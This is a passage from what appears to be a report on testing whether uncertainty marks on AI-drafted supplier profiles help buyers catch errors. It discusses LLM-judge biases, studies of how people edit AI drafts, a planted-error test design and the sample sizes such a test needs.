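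A judge can also be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, but it strongly favored one of the two positions, whichever answer was there. Swapping the answers reveals this bias, which repeating the same comparison would not.

Judges may also penalize the marks themselves. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Newer judges may have improved, but a tester can easily check for this bias by submitting the same correct entry with and without its flag and seeing whether the judge's verdict on its accuracy changes.

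### Testing with people

All these measures describe the draft, but the finance department will use the version the buyer has edited. She may remove errors, leave them in or add new ones.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) suggests that clinicians filter out some bad drafts. An automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 they used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they didn't. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's data, were rarer in the drafts they used, but a few subtle ones, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages, so it could easily be chance. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found a similar pattern when beginners edited AI descriptions of videos. The beginners filled in obvious omissions, but most left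 some subtle errors in place, and some edits introduced new problems.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for testing marks with people. Its 214 participants reviewed five AI plans and the drafts based on them. Three plans contained a plausible planted error and two were clean. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, but some participants first had to answer questions designed to make them think critically. Asking what a plan assumed reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, but participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step failed. A department that chose its marks by asking staff which they liked could likewise pick the wrong ones.

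In that study, each kind of error appeared in only one task, so it couldn't show which kinds people miss most. A test for the supplier profile should rotate the errors, so that each one appears in different profiles for different people. These four would cover the main risks:

| Planted error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | Revenue of £4.2 million | Clear it and ask Hexley |
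| Strengthened value | "ISO 9001 certified" | Change it to "working towards" |
| Real text in the wrong place | J. Pell as a customer reference | Remove the name |
| Missing field | No line for the payment-risk rating | Notice and restore it |

The last one is easy to forget, and it is hard to catch because nothing in a document shows what it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting, where a reviewer has to redo the work to find an omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence could have scored very well. The test of the supplier profile should therefore include clean profiles and count the correct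 values that people throw away.

The procedure could be:

1. Prepare a fixed set of fictional letters and profiles, some with planted errors and some without.
2. Make several versions of each profile: without marks, with a general notice at the top, with a mark beside each doubtful entry, and with the same marks in a list on the right. Keep the wording identical when only the position changes.
3. Make the marks as fallible as the assistant's own. If it flags 12 of 15 invented values and 8 correct ones, the test should include missed errors and false alarms in the same proportions.
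4. Assign the versions at random, give each person the letters, and ask for a profile that is ready to send. Tell people that the drafts may contain mistakes, but not how many.
5. Compare each final profile with the right entries, and show people afterwards what they missed.

The most important results are the share of planted errors that reach the final profile, the time each profile takes, and the share of correct values that people delete or change. The tester should report marked and unmarked errors separately, because a good list of marks may lead people to skim everything else.

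A test needs more people to detect a smaller effect. Under the cost rule, flags for 300-minute errors are worth using only if they raise the buyer's chance of noticing an error from 30% to at least about 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, a test would need about 185 planted errors per version. With four errors per person, comparing two versions would take more than 90 people, which is more than most purchasing departments have. Detecting a rise from 30% to 80% would take fewer than 20 errors per version. A department with ten buyers can therefore find out whether its marks work very well, but not whether they work just well enough to be worth using.

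The same buyers should repeat the test with new profiles a month or two later, to see whether they have begun to ignore the marks. The results can then replace the cost rule's invented figures for how often people notice errors and how long checking takes. If the buyers catch only 35% of flagged errors, the assistant should leave fields empty where mistakes are expensive, instead of filling them with flagged values.
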